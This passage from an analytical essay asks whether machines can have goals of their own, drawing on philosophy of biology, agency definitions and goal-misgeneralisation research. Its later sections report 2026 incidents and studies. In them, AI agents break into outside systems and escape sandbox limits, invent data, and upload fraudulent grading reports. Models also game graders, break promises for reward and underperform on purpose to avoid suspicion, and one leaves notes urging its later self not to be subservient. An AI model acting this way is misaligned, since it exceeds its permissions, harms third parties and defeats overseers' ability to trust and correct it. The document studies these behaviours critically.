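Yet machines might not need the lucky mistakes that Henrich's learners depend on because they can't tell in advance which changes will help. An AI that could reason its way to a better net, or test ten thousand designs in simulation, would be improving its skills in the way Pinker describes. How quickly AIs could add to human knowledge therefore depends partly on the old dispute over how much reasoning contributed to human inventions. Where inventions come mostly from reasoning, faster reasoning should produce them much more quickly. Other discoveries need trials in the real world, which can be slow. A badly prepared root may take years to make anyone ill, and faster reasoning won't shorten that wait unless someone has found a faster test.

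Henrich still expects people to have one advantage for some time, which is that they have "stuff they care about" and things they want to invent. For that reason, he is most interested in AI as an aid to human groups. His claim is about goals, which a theory of how knowledge accumulates can't settle.

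## Can a machine have goals of its own?

Some biologists and philosophers go further than Henrich and deny that a machine could have a goal, except as a figure of speech. If they are right, the third step of the argument, that some machines will act on goals of their own, fails for every machine. Other philosophers think a goal is whatever reliably steers a system's behaviour, and on that view a machine can have one just as an animal can.

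### The case from biology

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology in Vienna, gives a full version of the argument that a machine cannot have goals of its own. He compares living things with algorithms and finds three differences.

The first is that organisms make themselves, which biologists call *autopoiesis*. A living cell takes in nutrients, and its metabolism turns them into proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. A new protein is a loose chain that must fold into the right shape to work, and it folds properly only in the regulated fluid inside the cell. The cell regulates this fluid by moving substances through its membrane, which consists of fats and folded proteins that metabolism produces. Metabolism in turn depends on enzymes, which are also folded proteins. Each process therefore depends on the others,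 and the cell carries out all of them itself. Like a candle flame, the cell needs a constant supply of energy and matter from outside, but unlike the flame, it makes the parts that keep it going.

Jaeger derives goals from this circular arrangement. A cell that stops making itself falls apart, so it can succeed or fail at something even if nobody observes it. Its first goal is to go on existing, and "nobody told it to do so". A bacterium swimming towards sugar serves that goal without thinking about sugar. An algorithm, by contrast, works towards a target that people set, using data and a computer that people provided. Jaeger includes language models among such algorithms, since their developers built them to complete text. An algorithm also does nothing to stay in existence. Its owner can store it, erase it and reload it years later, and it will run as well as before.

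The second difference is that living things don't separate software from hardware. Engineers keep the two as separate as they can, so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, DNA works as a code, in which each group of three letters stands for an amino acid, but the enzymes that read the code are themselves built from it. They also have to fold before they can read anything, and the code contains no instructions for folding. This limits the comparison biologists sometimes make between DNA and a computer's tape, with the enzymes as the head that reads it, because a computer's tape doesn't help to build the head. Jaeger doesn't think a robot body would remove this difference, because designers have to supply a robot's sensors and motors and the rules connecting them to its software, whereas an animal grows its own.

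Jaeger bases the third difference on a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. Algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem has a defined starting point, a defined target and a limited set of possible steps between them, as in chess. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must work out what their problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because searching for what is relevant requires knowing where to search, which already requires some idea of what is relevant. A bacterium avoids this circularity because evolution has equipped it to tell food from poison, and because the difference matters to its survival. Jaeger writes that an algorithm, by contrast, "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

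Jaeger accepts that computers can simulate part of the cell's circular organisation, as programs that rewrite their own rules already do. He thinks any such simulation would be incomplete, based on contested mathematical arguments by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. It would also still run on hardware it had not made. If anyone ever creates AGI, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

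### A definition of agency

Jaeger draws on *Defining Agency* (2009), in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde looked for a definition that didn't rely on words such as "action" or "perception", which already assume an agent. They set three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line (individuality). It must be an active source of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry). And it must regulate this activity by norms that arise from its own organisation (normativity).

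Their test cases show what each condition excludes. Gas in a container is not an individual, because only the container holds it together. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor serves no norm, so it isn't an action. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions.

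The second condition is the hardest to pin down. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it obey the same physics on the way down, and neither spends much energy. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference with three equations, in which *S* is the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment and *Q* the set of conditions under which the two affect each other:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

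d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during some interval *T*, where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical, since system and environment each change in ways that depend on both. The third applies only to the agent, which for a time changes some of the conditions themselves, depending on its own state. The diver's leg muscles move the diver from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Similarly, the wind carries a gliding bird, but small movements of the bird's wings determine where it goes.

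The finished 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues describes an agent as a network of processes that need each other to keep going, which adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain the network. Anything alive qualifies, but an agent doesn't have to be alive. The processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. This definition is more permissive than Jaeger's position because it allows for agents that don't metabolise, although Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still starts from self-maintaining protocells and works up to human autonomy.

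*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT fails on individuality, because people build and maintain it and its own activity contributes nothing to its existence. It fails on normativity, because its training targets come from outside and nothing is at stake for it. The result for asymmetry is mixed. A bare language model only reacts to prompts, but one that writes plans and notes and then reads them back can partly steer what it does next. The paper compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself instructions.

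### Judging a system by what it does

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a different test, which doesn't depend on what a system is made of. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. One can work from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them, which he called the *intentional stance*. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a decent player can often guess it by assuming that the computer is trying to win. For Dennett, a system has goals if this assumption reliably predicts its behaviour. A lectern fails the test because assuming that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing about it that people didn't already know.

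One merit of the test is that it treats people, bats and computers alike. Ngo objects that it works only if we already know roughly which goals to expect, and we know this much less well for a large neural network than for other people. Looking afterwards for the goal that best fits the behaviour does not help either, because almost any behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal. Ngo therefore prefers to ask how a system makes its decisions.

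In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin, another philosopher, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Their actions affect what they encounter next, and they learn from the rewards that follow. Some also use a model of their surroundings to predict and compare where different actions would lead. Butlin thinks it reasonable to describe systems that do this as acting for reasons.

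In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can score high on one and low on another, so Dung thinks a profile usually conveys more than a plain yes or no. The AI industry uses the word "agent" far more loosely, which Bent (2025) criticizes in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. Bent would reserve the word for systems that have a lasting effect on their environment, pursue a goal through several steps and keep track of the current situation. The goal may come from outside the system, and Bent deliberately avoids claiming that such systems have agency in the philosophical sense.

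Ngo's own list has six traits, which he chose to identify systems that might seek influence in the world. All six come in degrees. The table applies them to a thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent like Astra.

| Trait | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understands that it is part of the world and affects it | None | None; it models a board, not the computer it runs on | Some; it can take its own earlier changes to a file into account |
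| Planning: considers many courses of action, including long ones | None | Very strong | Strong on many tasks |
| Consequentialism: chooses by the value of outcomes | Barely; it reacts to the present temperature | Strong, within the game | Partial; it also follows instructions and rules |
| Scale: takes account of effects far away and far ahead | One room | One game | Usually one task, which may last hours or days |
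| Coherence: all its parts pursue one plan | Trivially | Strong | Uneven, especially across separate jobs and copies |
| Flexibility: adapts its plan as things change | None | Strong on the board, none off it | Fairly strong, mostly within software |

A chess program plans moves better than any person and judges them entirely by their results, but it would be no more dangerous if it played ten times better, because it models only the board. An AI agent is weaker at planning than a chess program is at chess, but its plans can involve files, websites and people. Its goals usually end with the task, however, and a thousand copies working for a thousand users have no shared goal. A system that could reshape the world would need much more scale and coherence, or some way to combine many short tasks into a larger effect.

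Ngo doesn't expect these traits to appear automatically as AI becomes more intelligent. The human visual system does sophisticated work without having any goals, and he can imagine a language model that answers questions no person could and still lacks all six traits. He thinks a system will acquire the traits only if training favours them. But he expects companies to favour them, because a system that can work out for itself how to achieve something is more useful than one that needs to be told each step.

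### Does it matter where a goal came from?

Jaeger would say that all this describes skill at pursuing someone else's goals. "An algorithm's goals are ultimately always imposed from outside", he writes. But human goals came from outside too. Nobody chooses to like sugar, fear heights or love their children. Natural selection shaped these drives because ancestors who had them left more descendants, and upbringing added others. We still call them our own. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, people would have few goals of their own, or none.

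Jaeger could answer that a programmer can impose goals because a programmer has intentions, while evolution has none. But intentions don't seem to make the difference. If parents decide that their three-year-old will become a violinist and train her until she is one, and at forty she plays every day because she loves it, the goal is hers even though her parents intended her to have it. Jaeger's prediction about biology laboratories also counts against this answer. By his account, an organism that scientists had assembled from chemicals would have goals of its own as soon as it began to maintain itself, although its whole design came from their intentions.

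He has a better answer, that whether a goal is a system's own depends on the goal's present role rather than its history. An animal's hunger is its own because the animal will die unless it eats, and because it continually rebuilds the body that gets hungry. An algorithm loses nothing when it fails. This position is coherent, and it explains why sugar is good for a bacterium regardless of what any observer thinks. But accepting it means giving up the claim that a goal can't be a machine's own if it came from outside. The remaining dispute is whether a goal has to help keep the system in existence, or only has to steer what the system does.

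Requiring the first is a problem because many human goals have little to do with staying alive. People take vows of celibacy, spend decades on a theorem, or go on hunger strike so that strangers can vote. Jaeger says in a footnote that most self-sacrifice helps offspring, relatives or others of the same species, and he treats suicide as an oddity of the human condition. This doesn't seem to explain why someone would spend decades on a theorem. Barandiaran and Almendros have a fuller account, in which people maintain an identity as well as a body. A philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because writing good philosophy is part of who she is, and each time she does it she strengthens the habits that make her a philosopher.

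That explains human goals much better, but it also makes metabolism less important. If a self-sustaining web of habits can give someone goals, a machine might conceivably develop such a web, provided it had a lasting memory and its past work shaped what it took on next. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that today's language models have anything like this, but they allow that genuine digital agency may be possible.

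The word "goal" may cover two things that always occur together in animals but could occur separately in machines. One is that something matters to the system, and the other is that the system keeps working towards something. Jaeger makes a serious case that machines lack the first, but the second is usually more urgent for anyone who has to deal with a machine. If a program is diverting electricity from a hospital, the engineers need to know whether it will find another route when they block the one it is using.

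### How training can produce an unintended goal

In this functional sense, training can give a machine a goal of its own, because reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, whatever goal produces it. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, they earn the same rewards, and the system may learn either. The difference appears only when circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) examines such cases, using the term *goal misgeneralisation* for when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

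In one experiment, an agent moved through simple mazes containing keys and locked chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were more chests than keys. The researchers then put it in mazes with more keys than chests, where it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

An agent needs one key for each chest it opens. With three keys and six chests, every key leads to one more reward, so an agent that pursues keys for their own sake will do about as well as one that wants to open chests. With six keys and three chests, the last three keys are useless, but training gave the agent no reason to stop collecting them. The same paper describes an agent that learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

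In both cases, the reward went to what the researchers wanted, opened chests and collected coins, and the agents could still get through unfamiliar levels perfectly well. Human tastes have gone wrong in much the same way. A liking for sugar helped people when sweet food was scarce, and it persists now that sweet food is plentiful.

Nobody had asked for an agent that collects keys. Jaeger could point out that the goal still came from outside, because people chose the mazes, the rewards and the learning method, and as a statement about causes this is true. He might also call the behavior a malfunction, and say that the agent no more has a goal of collecting keys than a fast clock has a goal of running fast. But a fast clock doesn't look for another way to run fast when someone blocks its hands, while the agent found its way to keys through mazes it had never seen.

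Still, this was a small network playing a simple game, with no understanding of itself and no goals beyond the maze. The experiment shows that training can give a system an unintended goal, but not that such a goal would be ambitious. Finding out how often this happens in large commercial models would require experiments on those models. Ngo suggests that the scope of a system's goals could grow as its concepts broaden. For example, an agent rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might go on to gather them in the wider world. He calls such predictions speculative, but there is a human precedent. Some people try to influence events centuries ahead, though evolution never selected anyone for caring about them.

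### Whether goals can be measured

A test for unintended goals would help, but the Copenhagen philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that an objective one is possible. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they examine the two main approaches, which are observing a system's behavior and inspecting its internals.

The first approach follows Dennett. MacDermott and colleagues had proposed measuring how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal as well as possible. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two problem cases for this measure. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse looking for black holes behaves no differently from one wandering at random. If a second mouse is after the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what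 it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

Their most important objection is that behaviour does not determine how finely to describe a goal. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want the cheese now, or only want to stop other mice getting it. One can always add another condition to a proposed goal and get a new goal that fits the behaviour equally well.

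Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals in any standard form, because many different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. They also cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, without any need for the goal itself to be represented.

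Some researchers conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a certain model of agency fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They recommend observing how systems behave among other systems in realistic simulations instead of looking for goals.

The experiment is weak support for so broad a conclusion. The networks had learned to separate two groups of artificial data points, which is hardly a goal in the relevant sense. Failing to read a task from the raw weights of small networks is also little evidence of what researchers could find by examining a large model's activity while it works. The objection about description is much stronger, and the key-collecting agent illustrates it. During training, nobody could have told from its behaviour whether it was after keys or chests. Testing it in a different maze settled that question, though finer ones remained open.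 Rough answers can also be good enough to act on. Farmers can protect their hens from a fox even though no zoologist can say exactly whether it wants hens, meat or an end to its hunger.

### Whether reshaping the world requires biological agency

Jaeger argues that machines are not agents in the biological sense. He also thinks a misaligned AGI escaping human control is extremely unlikely, and that people should worry about the misuse of narrow AI instead. These conclusions about risk don't follow from his claim about agency without a further premise, that only biological agents can carry out long, open-ended projects in the world.

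Jaeger supports this premise partly by arguing that algorithms depend on people to affect anything physical. They act either by influencing their users or through equipment whose interfaces people have supplied. But equipment keeps working after people have supplied it, and influencing people can be a very effective way to change the world, as when a general with no weapon of his own wins a war. Dependence on people gives them an important chance to intervene, but it doesn't obviously limit what an algorithm could do if they didn't.

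The argument about large and small worlds is more promising, because it concerns what machines can do. A system that could never work out what its problem was would struggle to run a company. The argument's weakness is that Jaeger infers the nature of a model's problems from the form of its input. A language model receives a well-defined string of symbols, but the problem they describe may be as vague as any that people face, such as "Make this report better", which has no defined target. Jaeger also writes that a purely syntactic system has no double meanings, but Barandiaran and Almendros point out that language models can explain jokes.

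He could reply that what the models treat as relevant comes from the people who wrote their training text, and that the models will fail in situations no person has faced. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". Byrnes has a similar doubt about whether language models can form new concepts, but he expects a different algorithm to do so. The dispute is now about what particular machines can do, and their performance is better evidence of that than the biology of the cell.

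Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether a machine can complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency, and they leave the question open. They doubt it because mistakes accumulate when nobody is watching. A system that gets 98 per cent of a recipe right may still put the cake in the fridge. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and nothing corrects the failures, the chance of completing 35 steps without a failure is just under half. A person would notice the cake in the fridge because she wants to eat it. A machine needs another way to notice, but it may not need to want the cake. A programmer's tests can catch a fault in software, and so can a second model that checks the first one's work. The premise therefore depends partly on whether machines can correct their mistakes well enough without caring about the result.

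Progress in hardware could also weaken the first conclusion. Jaeger says an algorithm would have to make its own hardware for its own purposes to overcome the limits he describes, and he thinks nobody is close to building one. Self-sufficient AI would do at least part of this. A network of machines that ran and repaired its own mines, factories and power stations would come much closer than ChatGPT to meeting the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set in 2009.

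Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that AI's current lack of genuine agency may be a safety feature, because a system able to create its own norms could also revolt. They warn that systems without agency could still do harm, because language models could replace people who might have refused to cooperate with those in power.

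## Do today's AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them?

An AI agent that does something nobody asked for may be pursuing an assigned goal by means its users would have forbidden. It may also have learned a different goal in training, as the maze agent learned to seek keys. Or it may have a lasting aim that it carries from one task to the next, which is closest to what the argument from human achievement requires. Research and incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide plenty of evidence of agents overreaching on assigned tasks, some good evidence of goals learned in training, and very little evidence of lasting aims.

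### How steadily models pursue a given goal

A system that loses interest halfway through a job will not reshape anything, so it helps to know how hard language models try even when people tell them what to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated effort from ability. A poor chess player who concentrates on every move is more goal-directed, in their sense, than a grandmaster who plays carelessly. Their measure is

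*G* = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the system's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the score from acting at random, and *R*\* is the score the system would get if it made full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means full effort, and 0 means the system did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10 per cent. To estimate *R*\*, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated the height of the tower that a builder with those errors would produce. If random choices give a 15-centimetre tower, the model's measuring skill would allow one of 17 centimetres, and it builds one of 16, its score is 0.5.

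Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most of them fell short of full effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models could estimate heights reasonably well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. Prompts urging them to try harder helped somewhat. The shortfall may partly reflect difficulty rather than lack of effort, because the researchers assumed in their calculation that models can combine separate abilities without performing worse, and combining them may be harder than using each alone.

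Rajcic and Søgaard doubted that either behaviour or internals could reveal a system's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both together. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, to walk to a target square on a grid. It chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on grids seven squares wide and 79 per cent of the time on grids fifteen wide. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was heading for the target and not following a habit, as the agent in the coin experiment did by going right.

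Keys also distracted this model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of trials, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The key influenced the model even though nobody had made it a goal. The influence was weak, since the model nearly always still reached the target.

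The researchers also trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the target close to their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Many of the mistakes therefore seem to come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the target. But when the researchers edited the model's activity at the points where they had read the map, its moves did not change, so they have not established that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

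Both studies started from a goal the researchers had chosen, so they are a fair test of functional agency but a poor way to find goals nobody assigned. Most of what is known about unrequested behaviour outside such experiments comes from accidents.

### Assigned goals pursued too far

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to find a weakness in a piece of software and exploit it to retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but some left notes for each other on an internal system, got onto the internet, and searched other companies' computers for answers.

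Two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the incident. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. Redwood Research adds that these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, for roughly 5 per cent.

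OpenAI's explanation starts with the difficulty of the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longest tended to try the riskiest actions. Many had already got the hidden code by cheating. But they had read online that the scoring also checked whether a solver had used the intended weakness, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to try to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attacks gained them nothing.

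Some agents stopped working on their own test questions and instead collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Another had paused because attacking a real company seemed to exceed its instructions, then continued when a different agent posted "GO". Others refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". For a few days, some agents were acting on goals that they had picked up from other agents and that no person had assigned. This is the closest the incident came to a machine having a goal of its own. Still, these goals grew out of the test, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that they lasted beyond it.

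Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an earlier case, on 19 June, in which a single agent had the much more routine task of researching medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, which helps explain why nothing stopped it but not why it tried. OpenAI recorded the breach in August, while reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the Australian authorities in September.

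By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May and June. All but the last case in the table come from two Fortune articles by Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The last comes from Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*.

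| Assigned task | What the agent did | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Research a question using public data | Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access | An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct |
| Complete a test task | Paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet the testers had not given it | It found the wallet's details in public and reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" |
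| Find earnings figures for a Californian county | Used login details without permission, then invented the figures | It could not find the real ones |
| Answer a question and cite a web page | Uploaded a file so that it could cite it | It had calculated the answer and had no page to cite |
| Work only with files on its own machine | Put files on public websites for other agents to use | The agents could not reach each other's files |
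| Post benchmark results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service | Posted them on a public site for sharing code | OpenAI's models tended to forget instructions during long tasks |

In every row, the agent was trying to finish the job or to look as if it had. The behavior in the last row has the most ordinary explanation, which is forgetting. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. It would be surprising if that training worked on a system with a contrary aim.

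One disclosed case fits this pattern less easily. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The case shows at least that a developer cannot assume the grader will be more reliable than the model it grades.

These cases are weak evidence of how often agents overreach, because OpenAI decides what to publish. It didn't disclose that agents had made over 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki until outside researchers documented them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that the case was similar to ones it had already shared. The problem isn't confined to OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models.

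### The dispute over "rogue"

Critics object to the many headlines that call the agents in these cases "rogue". The word suggests that the agents turned on a blameless company, whereas they did what OpenAI had trained or permitted them to do. OpenAI assigned them to break into software, gave them problems that might be impossible, and ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public products. One of its teams had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the attack.

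Training probably made matters worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, explained that if the scoring program does not detect the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and similar cheating becomes more likely. The companies' own explanations also point to human decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both firms put much of the blame on operational mistakes and excessively difficult tasks.

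Others answer that overreach in pursuit of an assigned task is itself the worry. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such overreach "the most classic alignment failure of all" and connects it to older essays about genies that fully understand a wish and still grant it in a way nobody wanted. He thinks iterative testing can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but he compares merely patching each failure as it appears to sitting on a time bomb.

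The critics are right that a firm can't blame its agent if it trained the agent badly and left it unguarded. But "permitted" is too strong, since agents at Hugging Face wrote that their actions were "arguably unauthorized" and took them anyway. And even if a firm teaches an agent a bad habit by accident, other people still have to guard against it.

The source of the goals matters more to the argument from human achievement than the word does. The incidents mostly show AI systems acting with more autonomy than anyone wanted while pursuing goals that people had assigned.

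### Goals learned in training

Under Bengio's explanation, a model rewarded for cheating on many different tasks might learn a separate trick for each, or it might learn to work out what the grader (the program that scores its answers) rewards and produce that. In the second case, the model would have a goal nobody gave it and would pursue that goal in new tasks too.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this tendency, which the researchers, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, call reward-seeking. As with the keys and chests, they could not identify it from ordinary behaviour, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader acts just like one that aims to satisfy the developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. They therefore changed what the model believed about the grader.

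Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in code, while the company's leaders preferred double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used more single quotation marks in its code than the second, it was following the grader's preference over the leaders'. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the code runs, so the model had no other reason to favor one.

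The researchers checked their method by training three versions of an open model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders, and testing whether the method could tell them apart. It mostly could, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four kinds of test. The researchers attributed this partly to the open model's existing preference for the grader.

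They then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leaders, or leaders against an invented European law, changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots had not simply become more suggestible.

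In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The documents now said either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while the leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
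|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any invented documents. Its behaviour changed more when it believed that honesty would earn a reward, and it became honest. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. This makes ordinary good behaviour harder to interpret, because a model may keep its word in a test only because it expects a reward.

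Højmark and colleagues studied unfinished snapshots of one model, mainly on coding tasks. The increase was clear in two of their four main kinds of test and mixed in the other two. They can't rule out that the invented documents favoured the grader in some way they didn't notice. But the experiment is much better evidence than a collection of suspicious remarks, because it shows behaviour changing when only the model's beliefs about the grader and its rivals change. The same tendency was stronger in models that had learned to cheat on tests. Learning to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one open model, but only from 2 to 15 in another, Kimi K2.5.

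They also describe signs of the tendency in Anthropic's models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity found traces of the model attending to grading, though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Mythos once obtained a test's answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

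One reason to expect reward-seeking to grow is that working out what the grader wants helps with nearly all training tasks, while most habits help with only some. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij et al., 2026) makes the related mathematical prediction that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. If so, moving the coin around during training is the obvious way to stop an agent from learning to run right, but more variety of that kind might encourage a model to work out what the grader wants.

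Reward-seeking is a goal of the system's own, but an odd one for an agent that would reshape the world independently, because it depends on someone else's approval. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing ties a reward-seeker to its developers' wishes when no grader is present, and they raise the possibility that such a model might try to take over the scoring process. Their o3 experiments measure whose preferences the model follows, but do not test whether it would try to take over scoring.

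### Lasting goals of a system's own

In the disclosed case that sounds most like a declaration of independence, an unreleased version of Astra left notes during training instructing its later self to "feel no obligation to be subservient" and not to answer to companies or governments. According to Forlini, this happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher considered relatively infrequent but still worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol left more practical notes during its training, instructing its later self to hide mistakes and "be transparent only if asked".

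A system with a lasting goal would need a way to pass it on to its later self, so developers have good reason to watch for such notes. But the Astra notes closely resemble the prompts people have posted online for years to get chatbots to ignore their rules, so the model may have been reproducing a kind of text common in its training data. Hiding a mistake can help a system score well on its current task, whether or not it has a lasting goal.

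Another way to look for lasting goals is to give an agent nothing to do. Stefan Szeider (2025) tried this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, with 18 runs of six leading models. Each agent had a lasting memory, and the set-up kept feeding its own output back to it. Some agents chose projects and worked on them over many cycles. Others methodically investigated how they thought, or wrote about what kind of thing they were. Some models did the same sort of thing in every run. Idle models evidently have consistent inclinations, but writing about their own nature is far from planning to change the world. The 18 runs also can't show what agents would do over months with money and tools.

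In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn against drawing strong conclusions from evidence like this. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts half a century ago to teach apes human language. In the best-known story from that work, a chimpanzee named Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan. Enthusiasts thought she had invented a name for it, but she may simply have signed about the water and then about the bird. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory to test, and that research on scheming risks making the same mistakes.

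Coverage of the 2026 incidents gave them new examples. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote of models "colluding" through a "secret" message board, though models can use a shared folder without understanding secrecy. The quotations from agents' reasoning were also selected, and an investigator choosing from tens of thousands of messages can find a few that seem to support almost any interpretation.

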